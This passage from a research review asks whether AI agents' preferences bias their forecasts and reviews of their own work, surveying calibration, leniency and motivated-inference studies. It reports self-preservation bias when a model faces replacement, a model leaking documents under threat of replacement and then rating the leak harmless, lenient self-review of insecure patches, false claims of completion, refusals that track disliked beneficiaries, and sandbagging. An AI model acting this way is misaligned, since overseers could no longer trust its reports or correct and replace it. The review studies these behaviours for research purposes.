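To account for differences in effort, a researcher needs an independent estimate of what the agent could achieve. She can run the disliked tasks again with a strong appeal to try hard. Such an appeal improved the writing in 25 of Zhou and Ackerman's 28 combinations of model and task. If success on clean-ups rises from 60% to 75% and success on refactorings doesn't change, the agent was not trying its hardest on clean-ups. The result is a lower bound on what the agent could do, because an agent that deliberately underperforms can ignore the appeal.

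She can also ask for a forecast about another agent. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compares models' predictions about their own behaviour with their predictions about a generic agent's. On six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, the models predicted a rate 0.15 lower (on a scale from 0 to 1) for themselves. Where a high score reflects well on the model, they predicted a higher one for themselves. Their predictions about the generic agent matched their own actual behaviour at least as well as their predictions about themselves did. This suggests a quick test in which the agent forecasts the clean-up once for itself and once for an unnamed agent. However, the two sets of predictions ranked individual items differently, so the generic answer is not simply the agent's own answer with the bias removed.

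An experiment can keep the task fixed and change only the agent's stake in the result. Zhou and Ackerman changed the reward, and Kumar and colleagues changed the beneficiary. Neither team asked for a forecast, but either could have added one. If the agent gives the same clean-up task a 70% chance of success when it wants the result and 55% when it doesn't, the task's difficulty can't explain the difference.

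An agent's forecast can also change with the stakes for reasons other than preference. The agent may expect to work less hard for a result it doesn't want, which would make a lower forecast honest. Checking this requires having the agent attempt the task under both stakes. Changing the stakes also usually changes how the task is framed, which can change what the agent believes about it. Yang (2026), in *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, gave agents identical numbers framed as different questions in medicine, election forensics and geopolitical forecasting. The agents were more likely to say yes when the framing matched something they already thought likely. Some also searched more widely or chose a different analysis. An agent told that the data clean-up is for a hospital might therefore expect messier records and reasonably lower its forecast.

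The form of the question can also affect error. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, found that asking models to attach weights to a set of estimates raised three measures of error by 2 to 4 points. Small differences between conditions therefore mean little unless each condition uses the same forecast question.

A researcher could also change the preference. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) fits separate preference scores to the same 6,000 tasks for seven personas, which are characters that a model plays. If a persona that likes clean-ups forecasts them more generously than other personas do, the task can't explain the difference. Playing a character might change how well the model works, so the researcher would also need each persona to attempt the tasks.

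A role swap gives a model the same facts twice, with its own stake reversed. Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, wrote 1,000 scenarios in which a company could replace an AI system with a candidate that scored slightly better on average. Each model judged every scenario once as the deployed system and once as the candidate. The pair of answers has four possible patterns:

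| As the deployed system | As the candidate | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Replace | Replace | Consistent: the improvement is worth a switch |
| Keep | Keep | Consistent: the improvement is too small |
| Keep | Replace | Self-serving: each role favours itself |
| Replace | Keep | Each role votes against itself, probably from confusion |

A major advantage of the design is that nobody needs to know whether the upgrade is a good idea. Most of the 23 models tested showed the self-serving pattern in more than 40% of scenarios. A model answering at random would show it 25% of the time, but the more informative comparison is with the opposite pattern, which Migliarini and colleagues describe as extremely rare. The swap shows that the role changed the answer, but not which answer is wrong, so the researchers added a neutral role with nothing at stake.

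Role swaps are a limited test of task preference because the experimenter assigns the model its interest. A model that argues for its assigned side may be playing the part the prompt gave it. More generally, the designs with the tightest control are furthest from a model's own preferences.

| Design | Difficulty | Effort | Selection | Whose preference it tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced attempts at both tasks | Not controlled | Not controlled | Controlled | The model's own |
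| Matching on difficulty | Controlled, with an outside measure | Not controlled | Not controlled | The model's own |
| Estimate of achievable success | Not controlled | Partly controlled | Partly controlled | The model's own |
| New stake, same task | Controlled | Only with attempts under each stake | Controlled | Mostly the experimenter's |
| Role swap | Controlled | Controlled, if both roles judge the same worker | Controlled | The experimenter's |

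### An experiment that would measure all of it

A literature search found no study that measures preference, forecast and verified success on the same tasks, though one may exist. Nahum and colleagues came closest, but their models did not output a probability of success, and another model graded the results. Barkan and colleagues collected forecasts and verified results but not preferences. Of the three, Wang and colleagues measured only preferences. An experiment could measure all three as follows.

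1. The researcher collects 400 software jobs, half of them refactorings and half clean-ups. Each has an automatic test that decides whether the work succeeded, and the agent can neither see nor edit it. With 200 jobs of each kind, she can detect a gap of roughly 10 points or more.

2. On a different batch of jobs, in separate conversations, she offers models pairs of jobs in both orders and fits preference scores to their choices. The different batch keeps the winner's curse out of the results. She then picks two models with opposite tastes, one that prefers refactorings and one that prefers clean-ups. This should be possible, given how much models' occupational preferences differ.

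3. Each model forecasts its success on all 400 jobs, with read-only access to the files. The prompt says that the lead will assign jobs by lot, so the answer earns the model nothing. This is as close as she can get to its private estimate.

4. In new sessions, each model answers the same question about the same jobs, but the prompt now says that the lead will assign whichever job in a pair gets the higher forecast.

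5. Fresh copies of each model attempt every job several times without seeing any forecast. Half of the attempts include a strong appeal to try hard. A few other models also do all the jobs, and their success rates serve as the outside measure of difficulty.

6. The researcher calculates the gap from the raw results, then again among jobs of equal difficulty, and once more with the success rates from the attempts made under the strong appeal.

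If the gap disappears when the jobs are equally hard, it came from the hard-easy effect. If both models overrate refactorings by the same amount, refactorings probably look easier than they are, and preference has little to do with it. If each model overrates its own favourite, the error varies with preference rather than with the task. A gap that appears only in the fourth step would mean that the model's estimates were fair until they determined who got the work.

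Even the clearest of these results would leave one ambiguity, because each model might prefer the kind of job that it already overrates. To test this, the researcher could change the model's preference, through a persona or a different beneficiary, and see whether its forecasts for the same jobs also change.

The experiment also has to use jobs with a reliable automatic test, which favours programming over most office work. Wang and colleagues warn that recent models often recognise when they are being evaluated, and an agent that suspects a hidden test has good reason to forecast carefully. A gap of zero would therefore be weaker evidence about jobs that nobody can check, where an agent risks least by slanting its forecast.

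## How well agents predict and judge their own success

Agents are generally overconfident, and any effect of preference on their forecasts comes on top of that. To detect this effect, a researcher first has to know how large the overconfidence is and how it varies from task to task.

### Estimates before, during and after the work

Kaddour and colleagues measured the error on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software repairs that change an average of 107 lines across about four files. Agents built on GPT-5.2-Codex solved 35% of the tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 27%, and Gemini 3 Pro 22%. For each task, a second agent built on the same model estimated the chance of success. It could read and search the code but not run it, so it couldn't see the test results.

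Before the work, the second agent had the task description and the code. During the work, it read the first agent's record up to the 25%, 50% and 75% points. After the work, it reviewed the finished patch. In a variant of this review, the prompt told it to look for bugs and gaps before giving a number.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
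| Overestimate before the work (points) | 35 | 77 | 37 |
| Overestimate in an ordinary review | 39 | 55 | 34 |
| Overestimate in a bug hunt | 26 | 40 | 20 |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC in an ordinary review | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC in a bug hunt | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

The average overestimate is one measure of calibration, but it can hide errors that cancel out, so researchers also compute the expected calibration error. They sort the forecasts into bands, take the distance between the average forecast and the success rate in each band, and average those distances, giving more weight to bands with more forecasts. For GPT-5.2-Codex's forecasts before starting work, this error was 0.35, the same as its average overestimate. The two figures match only when the errors in all the bands are in the same direction, so the model overestimated its chances at every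 level of confidence it used.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination, or how well an agent's forecasts separate the tasks it completes from those it fails. It is the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

An agent can be good at discrimination and bad at calibration, or the reverse. Before starting work, Gemini 3 Pro gave nearly every task about a 99% chance of success. Subtracting 77 points would make its forecasts right on average, but a team lead still couldn't use them to choose between two jobs, because both would come out at about 22%. An agent that gave 90% to every job it would finish and 80% to every job it would fail might be poorly calibrated, but if only one of two jobs would succeed, it would always have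 the higher forecast. A lead needs discrimination to choose between jobs, and calibration to decide whether a job is worth starting and how carefully to check it.

All three models did badly on both, and the lead would have been better off using each model's overall success rate than any of its estimates. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the result (1 for success, 0 for failure), so lower is better. GPT-5.2-Codex solves 35% of these tasks, and forecasting 35% every time would score 0.23, while the model's own best score was 0.31. The same two scores were 0.17 and 0.51 for Gemini 3 Pro, and 0.20 and 0.26 for Claude Opus 4.5.

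The forecasts barely follow the results, so something else must be influencing them, and Kaddour and colleagues suspect the look of the patch. One task was to expose a new dark-mode setting in the web browser qutebrowser. Before the work, the estimator put the chance of success at 45%, because the solver would need to know exact names inside another program with no reference to consult. After seeing the patch, the estimator judged the logic sound and raised its estimate to 82%, but the patch failed. In all three models, the estimates made before the work separated successes from failures slightly better than the ordinary reviews did, although the reviewers had more information. With only 100 tasks, each of these differences could be due to chance. Nobody has tested whether task preference also affects such forecasts, but they follow the results so weakly that it could have a large influence.

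Claude Opus 4.5's estimates became better calibrated during the work but worse at distinguishing tasks that would succeed from tasks that would fail. The average estimate fell from 58% to 37% to 17%, ending ten points below the true rate. The estimates fell by 46 points on tasks that succeeded and by 38 points on tasks that failed, and the AUROC dropped from 0.62 to 0.52. Kaddour and colleagues call this "cold feet". A lead who stopped jobs when the estimate dropped would have stopped both jobs that would succeed and jobs that would fail.

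Barkan and colleagues got a different result when they asked the working agent itself. Ten models attempted tasks from SWE-bench Verified, which is easier than the related SWE-bench Pro, and re-estimated their chance of success after every tool call. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o, the weakest of the ten, became substantially less so. The Sonnet models' confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve, but it also rose, more slowly, on tasks they went on to fail. Models that reason before answering did no better than the others. The two experiments used different models and tasks, so the contrast may mean little. But these agents assessed their own work in progress, while the estimator in the other experiment read another agent's record. That may also explain the contrast, because models judge their own work differently from the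 work of others.

### Why asking for bugs helped

The bug hunt lowered the overestimates by 13 to 15 points and gave the best calibration for all three models. Kaddour and colleagues attribute this to ordinary reviewers noting what is good about a patch and rarely trying to break it. For example, one patch that failed had added an identifier to the fields that a library website requests from its search engine. The ordinary reviewer saw a small, sensible change and gave it an 85% chance of success. The bug hunter followed the data further, noticed that a later function would drop the new field before it reached the user, and gave it 25%. The bug hunt took about 23 steps per patch instead of 13 and cost $0.52 instead of $0.23.

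A prompt that asks for bugs might simply lower all of a model's estimates. When only about three in ten patches work, that improves calibration even if the model has learned nothing about the patches. Kaddour and colleagues checked for this by comparing how far estimates fell on patches that passed and patches that failed. GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates fell by 11 points on passing patches and 12 on failing ones, so the prompt only lowered them almost uniformly. Claude Opus 4.5's fell by 8 points on passing patches and 16 on failing ones, and Gemini 3 Pro's by 5 and 18. These two models probably did find real faults, although neither difference was statistically significant.

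Asking all three models didn't help much unless they were looking for bugs. In their ordinary forecasts before the work, the models agreed on pass or fail for 87% of tasks, but only 13% of those shared forecasts were correct. When looking for bugs, they agreed on 44% of tasks and were right on 38% of those. Agreement among agents is therefore weak evidence that a task is feasible, since they tend to share the same optimism.

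Newer models have replaced all three, and a search found no repeat of the experiment on the newer ones. The tasks were also all software repairs with automatic tests, which make overconfidence easy to measure. Overconfidence may be higher or lower in work that nobody can score.

### What overconfidence costs an agent that chooses its work

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do LLMs know what they're capable of?*, calculated what such forecasts would cost an agent that takes on paid work. They used models' recorded forecasts and results on short Python tasks, and applied the rule that the agent accepts a contract if its stated chance of success is above a threshold T. The agent earns r if it succeeds and pays c if it fails. A contract with a true success probability p is worth accepting when the expected gain, pr, is more than the expected loss, (1 − p)c, which means p must be above c/(r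 + c). If success earns $1 and failure costs $1, the threshold is 50%.

The average profit per contract offered is:

profit = r × f × TPR − c × (1 − f) × FPR

Here f is the share of contracts the agent can fulfil. TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of those it accepts. FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of impossible contracts it accepts. Barkan and colleagues set f to one half and both r and c to $1, which reduces the formula to (TPR − FPR)/2. An agent that knew its abilities perfectly would accept every contract it could fulfil and no others, and would earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered.

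GPT-4.1's forecasts all exceeded the 50% threshold, so it would accept every contract, fail half of them, and break even. In this setup it would only miss out on a profit, but on harder contracts it would lose money. If it could fulfil only 30% of them, accepting them all would lose an average of 40 cents per contract, while declining them all would lose nothing.

Recalibration means correcting the forecasts with the agent's actual record. Barkan and colleagues did this by finding the confidence threshold at which accepting contracts would have earned the most. For GPT-4.1 the best threshold was 0.97, so it should have accepted a contract only when it was almost certain of success. That would have raised its profit to about 10 cents, a fifth of what it would have earned with perfect self-knowledge. No threshold can recover the other 40 cents, because a threshold changes how many contracts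 the agent accepts but not how it ranks them, and GPT-4.1 ranked them poorly.

Recalibration also helped only when the mix of contracts was fairly balanced. An agent does best to accept everything if nearly all contracts are within its abilities, and to decline everything if nearly none are, because in both cases a weak signal about individual contracts isn't worth acting on. The 10 cents is optimistic, since Barkan and colleagues chose the threshold with full knowledge of the results. They note that an agent wouldn't normally have this knowledge, though a user who has kept records might.

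In the longer paper that followed, Barkan and colleagues let the models decide which contracts to accept. Each model received nine contracts in a row, on average half of them within its abilities, and could look back at its earlier submissions and their outcomes. The prompt warned that failing an accepted contract was a sign of overconfidence. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its forecasts and kept earning about nothing. Claude Sonnet 3.5 cut the share of contracts it accepted to about half by the fifth one, and its profits rose. It got no better at telling which contracts it could complete, so it earned more by being more selective, much as if it had raised its threshold for accepting. Every model remained overconfident after failing half of the time.

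The models' decisions were sensible given their forecasts. A single cut-off in stated confidence, adjusted for how much a model had already won or lost, predicted almost all of its decisions to accept or decline. This suggests that the confidence a model reports is close to the confidence it acts on. When only its own profit is at stake, its mistakes seem to come from the estimate. However, the contracts paid the same for every task, so the experiment can't show whether agents still report their confidence honestly when they prefer one job to another.

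### How far recalibration can go

Platt scaling is a more flexible form of recalibration than a threshold. It fits a smooth curve from stated confidence to actual success. When Kaddour and colleagues applied it to GPT-5.2-Codex's ordinary reviews, the expected calibration error fell from 0.42 to 0.01, well below the bug hunt's 0.30. But the curve preserves the order of the forecasts, so the AUROC stays at 0.58. Most of the corrected forecasts are presumably near 35%, which is accurate on average but of little help in predicting whether a particular job will succeed.

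*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) also found in tests that agents' stated confidence was useful for ranking but needed recalibration before anyone could read it as a probability. The paper attributes the overconfidence to commitment, since an agent that has already settled on an action has a reason to justify it.

Better discrimination requires new information or training. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small open-weight model, Qwen2.5-7B, to state at every step how likely it was to finish the task. The reward for each statement depended on how the whole attempt ended:

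reward = 1 − (c − Y)²

Suppose an agent's reward is 1 − (Y − c)², where c is its stated probability of success and Y is 1 if the attempt succeeded and 0 if it failed. If the true chance of success is 50%, an agent that says 90% receives 0.99 when it succeeds and 0.19 when it fails, or 0.59 on average. An agent that says 50% receives 0.75 either way. Statisticians call this a proper scoring rule, because stating the true chance always earns the highest average reward.

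In ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores, the training cut the expected calibration error from 0.42 to below 0.12 without lowering the model's success rate. An agent's confidence can rank steps correctly because it reflects how easy the task is, how well the attempt is going, or how close the attempt is to its end. Hathidara found that the trained model's confidence at the first step predicted which tasks it would fail, but was much less able to separate good attempts from bad ones at the same task. Distinguishing between tasks is more useful to a lead choosing between two jobs. The model is far smaller than the agents that companies deploy, so the result mainly shows that this kind of training can work.

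Models may also have usable information about their chances of success that their stated estimates leave out. In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026) read signals from the internal activity of small open-weight models as they worked on Bash, SQL and Python tasks. These signals predicted success better than methods based on the models' output.

Recalibration can also remove a preference gap, whatever its cause, if the lead has enough results to fit separate curves for refactorings and clean-ups.

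### Leniency toward one's own work

Agents also judge finished work, often their own. For example, a coding agent may write a patch and then decide whether it is ready to merge. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested whether models rate the same work more favorably when it appears to be their own.

The experiment varied where the work appeared in the conversation. In the baseline, a user presented it in a new conversation as a proposal to evaluate. In the "previous turn" version, the work was in the model's own earlier reply, and the user then asked for a rating. In the "same turn" version, the model produced the work and rated it in a single reply. The rating scale ran from 0 to 10.

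The main tests covered four kinds of work. In the first, models rated whether their patches for real software issues were correct. In the second, the researchers planted code comments that steered models toward insecure patches, kept the insecure patches that resulted, and asked models how risky they were and whether to approve them. The third used 200 written scenarios of computer use, half of them involving phishing or scam emails. In the fourth, a model with access to a company's email was threatened with replacement and could leak confidential documents. The researchers say they tested ten models but list eleven, including Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemma 3 27B, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

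Leniency was common and sometimes extreme. In one setting, models were five times as likely to approve an insecure patch when it appeared as their own work. In the email simulation, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new conversation, but 0 in the conversation where it had leaked them. Swings in the other direction were five to ten times rarer. Letting models reason longer before rating made no consistent difference.

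The leniency also made the models worse at telling good work from bad. It raised the ratings of incorrect patches more than those of correct ones. In the baseline, the correctness ratings separated working from failing patches almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99. The AUROC fell to 0.92 when the patch was in the model's previous turn and to 0.89 when it was in the same turn. The baseline figure is far higher than any Kaddour and colleagues found, probably because their patches were harder to judge.

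Average ratings stayed within about half a point of each other whether the prompt credited the patch to the model itself, to another model or to nobody. Ratings depended instead on where the patch appeared in the conversation and whether the model had really written it. When a model rated another model's code placed where its own earlier reply would be, the leniency often vanished. Khullar and colleagues warn that developers who test a reviewing agent on stored examples may overrate it, because the leniency appears mostly when the agent reviews what it has just done.

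The effect doesn't extend to everything attributed to the model. When models rated the harmfulness of essays they hadn't written, seven of ten judged the same essay more harshly in their own reply than in a new conversation. Gemma 3 27B was harsher by 2.4 points.

Khullar and colleagues recommend moving the work into a new conversation before asking a model to rate it. This should remove the leniency, but the general overconfidence remains. The reviewers in Kaddour and colleagues' experiment were separate agents that saw only the finished patch, and they still overestimated its chances by 34 to 55 points.

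Kaddour and colleagues also checked whether models favour patches from their own family. Over 25 tasks, GPT-5.2-Codex gave its own patches an average rating of 74% and Gemini 3 Pro's patches 51%. Gemini 3 Pro gave its own patches 72% and GPT-5.2-Codex's 91%. Both models therefore rated GPT-5.2-Codex's patches about 20 points higher. Those patches also passed more often on the full set of 100 tasks (35% against 22%), so GPT-5.2-Codex's apparent favouritism may have been partly accurate judgement.

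### Defending a choice

Choice-supportive bias is a related tendency in people to remember and describe what they chose more favourably than what they turned down. *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators* (Zhuang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) tested for it in 19 models from the GPT, Claude, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families.

One agent chose between two candidates, each with three good, three bad and three neutral traits assigned at random. A second agent was told of the decision and explained what the neutral traits showed about each candidate. GPT-4o scored each explanation from −5 (unfavourable) to 5 (favourable). Most models described the chosen candidate's neutral traits in neutral or positive terms, and every model described the rejected candidate's in negative terms. Because the traits were assigned at random, they can't justify the difference.

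Changing "was chosen" to "was chosen by you" in the evaluator's standard prompt raised the chosen candidate's average from 2.3 to 3.5 and lowered the rejected one's from −1.6 to −2.3. This appears to conflict with Khullar and colleagues' finding that statements of authorship hardly matter, but the tasks differ, since interpreting a vague trait leaves more room for a charitable reading than rating a patch does. Zhuang and colleagues also gave the test to 284 people, most of them with university degrees, who scored 2.11 for their choice and −2.17 for the alternative, a stronger bias than many of the models showed.

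Seeing its earlier answer can also make a model less likely to change it. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city, then gave it a chance to revise, sometimes with advice from another model. It switched 13.1% of the time when its first answer was visible and 32.5% when it was hidden. The models in the study also gave too much weight to advice that contradicted them. An agent may therefore stand by its account of its work when a lead first questions it, then concede too much once she says it is wrong.

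### Why leniency is not yet a preference among tasks

An agent can have any of these biases without preferring one kind of work to another. Khullar and colleagues compared ratings of the same work in two positions, so we can't infer from their results whether a model is more lenient toward some kinds of work than others. If the coding agent is equally lenient toward its refactorings and its clean-ups, the leniency acts like general overconfidence and doesn't change the lead's choice between them.

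Leniency could still differ between tasks for reasons other than preference. Agents are more lenient on incorrect work, so they will overrate a kind of task more if they fail at it more often. Suppose an agent overrates its failures by 20 points and its successes by 5. If it succeeds on 50% of refactorings and 70% of clean-ups, it will overrate refactorings by 12.5 points on average and clean-ups by 9.5. The 3-point difference would look like a small preference for refactorings, although the agent treats every failure the same way.

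In a preference-driven error, the agent's preference distorts its forecast, whereas in choice-supportive bias the agent chooses first, for whatever reason, and then describes its choice favourably. A model that tends to pick the first option in a list could pick the refactoring because of its position and then give the lead a sincere-sounding case for it. The lead would have trouble telling this model from one that had wanted the refactoring from the start. *AgentSWE* (2026) reports that coding agents also sometimes claim completions that their own records contradict, and such claims need a different explanation from a generous rating.

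These biases can reinforce an agent's preferences. An agent that prefers refactorings to clean-ups and chooses its own jobs will do more refactorings. If it reviews its work leniently and keeps notes on how its jobs went, the notes will contain many inflated reports about refactorings and few about clean-ups, and an agent that reads them later may overestimate its chances on refactorings. To separate preference from leniency, a researcher could assign both kinds of job at random and have the agent rate each result twice, once in the conversation where it did the work and once in a new one. Among jobs matched on whether they succeeded, a preference would show up as a larger gap between the two ratings for the kind of work the agent likes. Neither Khullar and colleagues nor Zhuang and colleagues sorted their tasks by what the models prefer.

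## Whether wanting an outcome changes the forecast

Testing whether wanting an outcome changes a forecast requires making the outcome more or less welcome while keeping the facts the same. Several teams have done this with bets, charities, companies and a model's own replacement, but none compared forecasts for kinds of task the model likes and kinds it dislikes. Their results are therefore evidence about whether a preference changes an estimate or report, and apply only by analogy to a coding agent that likes refactoring.

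### A tilt that needs no preference

A model might overrate good outcomes in general, whoever benefits from them. Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, tried to measure such a tilt without knowing any true probabilities. They wrote 60 short scenarios about things like exams, home repairs and product launches. For each one, they asked 16 models for the chance of the good outcome and, separately, for the chance of the bad one. The two answers should add up to 100, and the researchers scored the departure as:

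Skew = P(good) − (100 − P(bad))

Fourteen models had a positive Skew, ranging from +4.2 for Gemini 3.1 Pro to +16.6 for GLM-4.7-flash. Cho and Koshiyama call these models optimistic and call Claude Opus 4.6 (−5.1) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (−7.7) pessimistic.

These labels don't follow from the formula. Skew equals P(good) + P(bad) − 100, so swapping the two answers leaves it unchanged. A coding agent that gives a refactoring a 75% chance of success and a 40% chance of failure has a Skew of +15, as does one that says 40% and 75%. An agent that says 75% and 25% when the true chance of success is 50% has a Skew of zero, although it is too optimistic. In a subset of the runs, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave good outcomes an average probability of 49.8% and bad outcomes 56.4%, yet it counts as optimistic, with a Skew of +6.1.

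A positive Skew reflects a tendency to overrate whichever outcome the question names. GPT-5.4-mini averaged 57.3% for good outcomes and 55.8% for bad ones, which Cho and Koshiyama describe as joint inflation, not directional optimism. If a team lead asks such an agent how likely the refactoring is to succeed and how likely the clean-up is to fail, both answers will be too high, and the refactoring will look better only because of how she worded the questions.

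The paper's "alignment effect" is the change in Skew from a base model, which has only learned to predict text, to its chat version, which was further trained as an assistant. Cho and Koshiyama compared 11 such pairs. Skew fell in all five Qwen pairs, by 5.6 to 16.2 points, and rose in all four Llama pairs, by 15.2 to 40.9 points. They hypothesize that Llama's training rewarded helpfulness more and Qwen's rewarded truthfulness more. For two of the Llama base models, only about 60% of the answers were in a usable format. The comparison is good evidence that post-training changes how models answer paired questions, but the formula can't show whether that training makes them more hopeful.

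The type of question also mattered. In a pilot with seven models and ten scenarios, the researchers asked how strongly each model would recommend an action and, separately, its alternative. Six of the seven models now had a negative Skew, between −13 and about −70. Cho and Koshiyama interpret this as caution, but the scores show only that the models rated both options low. A lead who has measured the bias in an agent's forecasts can't apply the same correction to its recommendations.

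The scenarios concern strangers, and the model has no stake in their outcomes. Rephrasing them to be about the user or the user's friend changed the result by less than 2 points. The tilt therefore counts as general overconfidence.

### Characters who hope to win

Psychologists have long studied wishful thinking, in which people rate an outcome as more likely because they want it. *Investigating Motivated Inference in Large Language Models* (Yongsatianchot and Marsella, 2025) tested whether models do the same. The researchers gave four models (GPT-4o, Gemini Flash 2.0, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and DeepSeek V3) scenarios about drawing balls from an urn, a hurricane, American football and quidditch, the sport in the Harry Potter novels. Each prompt presented the probability of one outcome, such as 50%, as an average from simulations. The researchers varied how good or bad that outcome would be. In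 some versions the model was asked to imagine being in the situation, and in others it played a named character, such as a 45-year-old professional living in Florida.

Without a role to play, the models repeated the stated probability. The full pattern, with desirable outcomes rated too high and undesirable ones too low, appeared clearly in two cases, both sports scenarios with a named character. When a football result had a stated chance of 50%, Claude Sonnet 3.7 gave an average estimate of 66.5% if the character badly wanted it and 40.0% if the character dreaded it. DeepSeek V3 gave 62.5% and 33.0% for quidditch. No model showed this effect in the urn scenario.

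In a second urn experiment, Yongsatianchot and Marsella tried harder to produce the effect, using ten models in all. They told the models to consider human biases, and in one condition added that the character felt "really hopeful about the outcome". Three models then showed the full pattern. Claude Opus 3 estimated a 65.7% chance of the most desirable outcome and a 35.5% chance of the least desirable one. But the added sentence also raised some models' estimates when nothing was at stake, so part of the effect came from acting out hopefulness.

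The study tested whether a preference changes an estimate, but the preference belonged to a fictional character. The prompt also contained the right answer, which left little room for error. The models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones could behave differently.

### Outcomes the model itself favours

Effects are larger when the model isn't given the answer. In the giraffe-spot bet, Betley and colleagues set the threshold at each model's median estimate without the bet, so a model that ignored the bet would trigger the good donation half the time. They scored bias from 0 (half the estimates trigger the good donation) to 1 (all of them do). Across nine estimation questions, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about 0.8, meaning about 90% of their estimates triggered the good donation. GPT-5.6 scored 0.16, or 58%.

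Betley and colleagues also tried variants of the bet. The bias persisted when they replaced the unnamed good cause with UNICEF, and it was among the strongest when the only consequence was that the user and the friend would have to run 200 metres naked. In another version, the estimate decided only whether the user or the friend would pick the charity, and Claude models still leaned toward the user, though less than before. The bias therefore doesn't require a good cause, and some of it may come from taking the user's side.

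In another experiment, models first scored 100 leisure activities from 0 to 100 by preference. In new conversations, they had to choose at random between two of the activities for a group of friends. GPT-5.5's scores had a correlation of 0.82 with how often it picked each activity. The correlation fell to 0.53 when the model had a tool that returned the current time, which it could have used as a source of randomness. GPT-5.5 often looked up the time before deciding which digits would mean which activity. With a coin-flipping tool, which has an obvious rule for turning the result into a choice, the correlation fell to 0.14. The scores might partly reflect what the model thought was good for the friends, since they correlated highly with its ratings of how good each activity was for them.

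The same team also found bias in advice that contained no estimates. A user with an interesting job had an offer of a better-paid but duller one, and asked for research papers on how much interesting work matters. One classic paper argues that employees can make a dull job more meaningful by reshaping it, which favours taking the offer. Claude Fable 5 cited this paper in 50% of its answers when the offer came from Anthropic and in 15% when the user was thinking of leaving Anthropic. It also summarised the paper as more favourable to taking the offer when the offer came from Anthropic. An agent could slant a feasibility report in the same way, by choosing which true facts about a repository to mention.

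### Advice and performance

If preferences shape what a model says about an outcome, they might also shape how well it works toward that outcome. Slama and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute tested both in the same five models. The models come from two providers, and the team doesn't name them.

The researchers first measured preferences over 72 entities that could receive donations. Each model chose between all 2,556 possible pairs five times and also ranked 36 of the entities directly. The two methods agreed closely, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.92.

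When a user asked in separate queries which of two entities to donate to, the resulting rankings correlated at 0.94 to 0.98 with the models' own preferences. When the user instead asked how to divide $100,000 among the 36 entities, the correlations were 0.80 to 0.91. These figures are so high partly because the preference and advice questions are nearly the same, and a model that prefers one entity has little reason to recommend another. The pairwise prompt also acknowledged that the decision was subjective, which Slama and colleagues note may have given the models permission to use their own tastes. Since no donation is the correct one, agreement between preference and advice isn't an error in itself.

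The models also refused more often when the choice involved entities they liked less. To measure this, the researchers removed the prompts they had used to discourage refusals and counted how many attempts, up to 100, each model needed to give a usable answer. Preference rank and refusal rank correlated at 0.57 to 0.83 in all five models. The reasons for refusing also differed in three of the models, which called the choice a personal decision in 51% to 61% of refusals about the least-liked quarter of entities, compared with 96% to 99% for the most-liked quarter.

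The study measured performance on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. The user was supposedly in a competition and would donate the winnings to one of the 72 entities, so a correct answer helped that entity. On the larger set of 9,427 questions, two models were more accurate for entities they preferred, with correlations of 0.55 and 0.64. One tended to be more accurate for entities it liked less, and two showed no relationship. Even where the correlations were strong, the differences were tiny. One model's accuracy rose from 88.9% for its least-preferred entities to 89.5% for its most-preferred ones, or about 64 more correct answers. One model refused more often when a disliked entity would benefit, another refused more often when a liked one would, and two never refused.

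The last test used agentic tasks, with access to a command line, Python and web search. The models attempted 53 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, and 16 from Cybench, a set of security challenges. Each run benefited one of the model's five favourite or five least favourite entities, and each model attempted every pairing of task and entity five times. None of the models did significantly better for its favourites on either benchmark. Slama and colleagues caution that this test could not detect small effects. Even if every run were independent, the margin of error on the difference would be about 4 points for GAIA and 7 points for Cybench at a success rate near 50%, which is too wide to detect an effect as small as the one on BoolQ.

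The split suggests that preferences change advice more readily than performance. A model can easily change its advice, which nobody can mark wrong, but to perform worse it has to give a worse answer to a question with a known solution. Slama and colleagues suggest that training models to be helpful may create strong pressure to do well regardless of who benefits, which fits Zhou and Ackerman's finding that a preferred reward didn't improve models' writing. Betley and colleagues also tried to get current models to underperform on tests of dangerous capabilities for the sake of the models' own values, and found no such effect.

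Preference did affect effort in the persistence experiment. Betley and colleagues asked models to send a recipient a small amount of bitcoin using a payment tool that always failed. The number of attempts correlated with how much the model said it liked a donation to that recipient, at 0.62 for Claude Opus 4.8, 0.50 for GPT-5.5 and 0.42 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. More attempts couldn't improve the result because the task was impossible. On GAIA or Cybench, extra persistence raises the score only if it turns a failure into a success.

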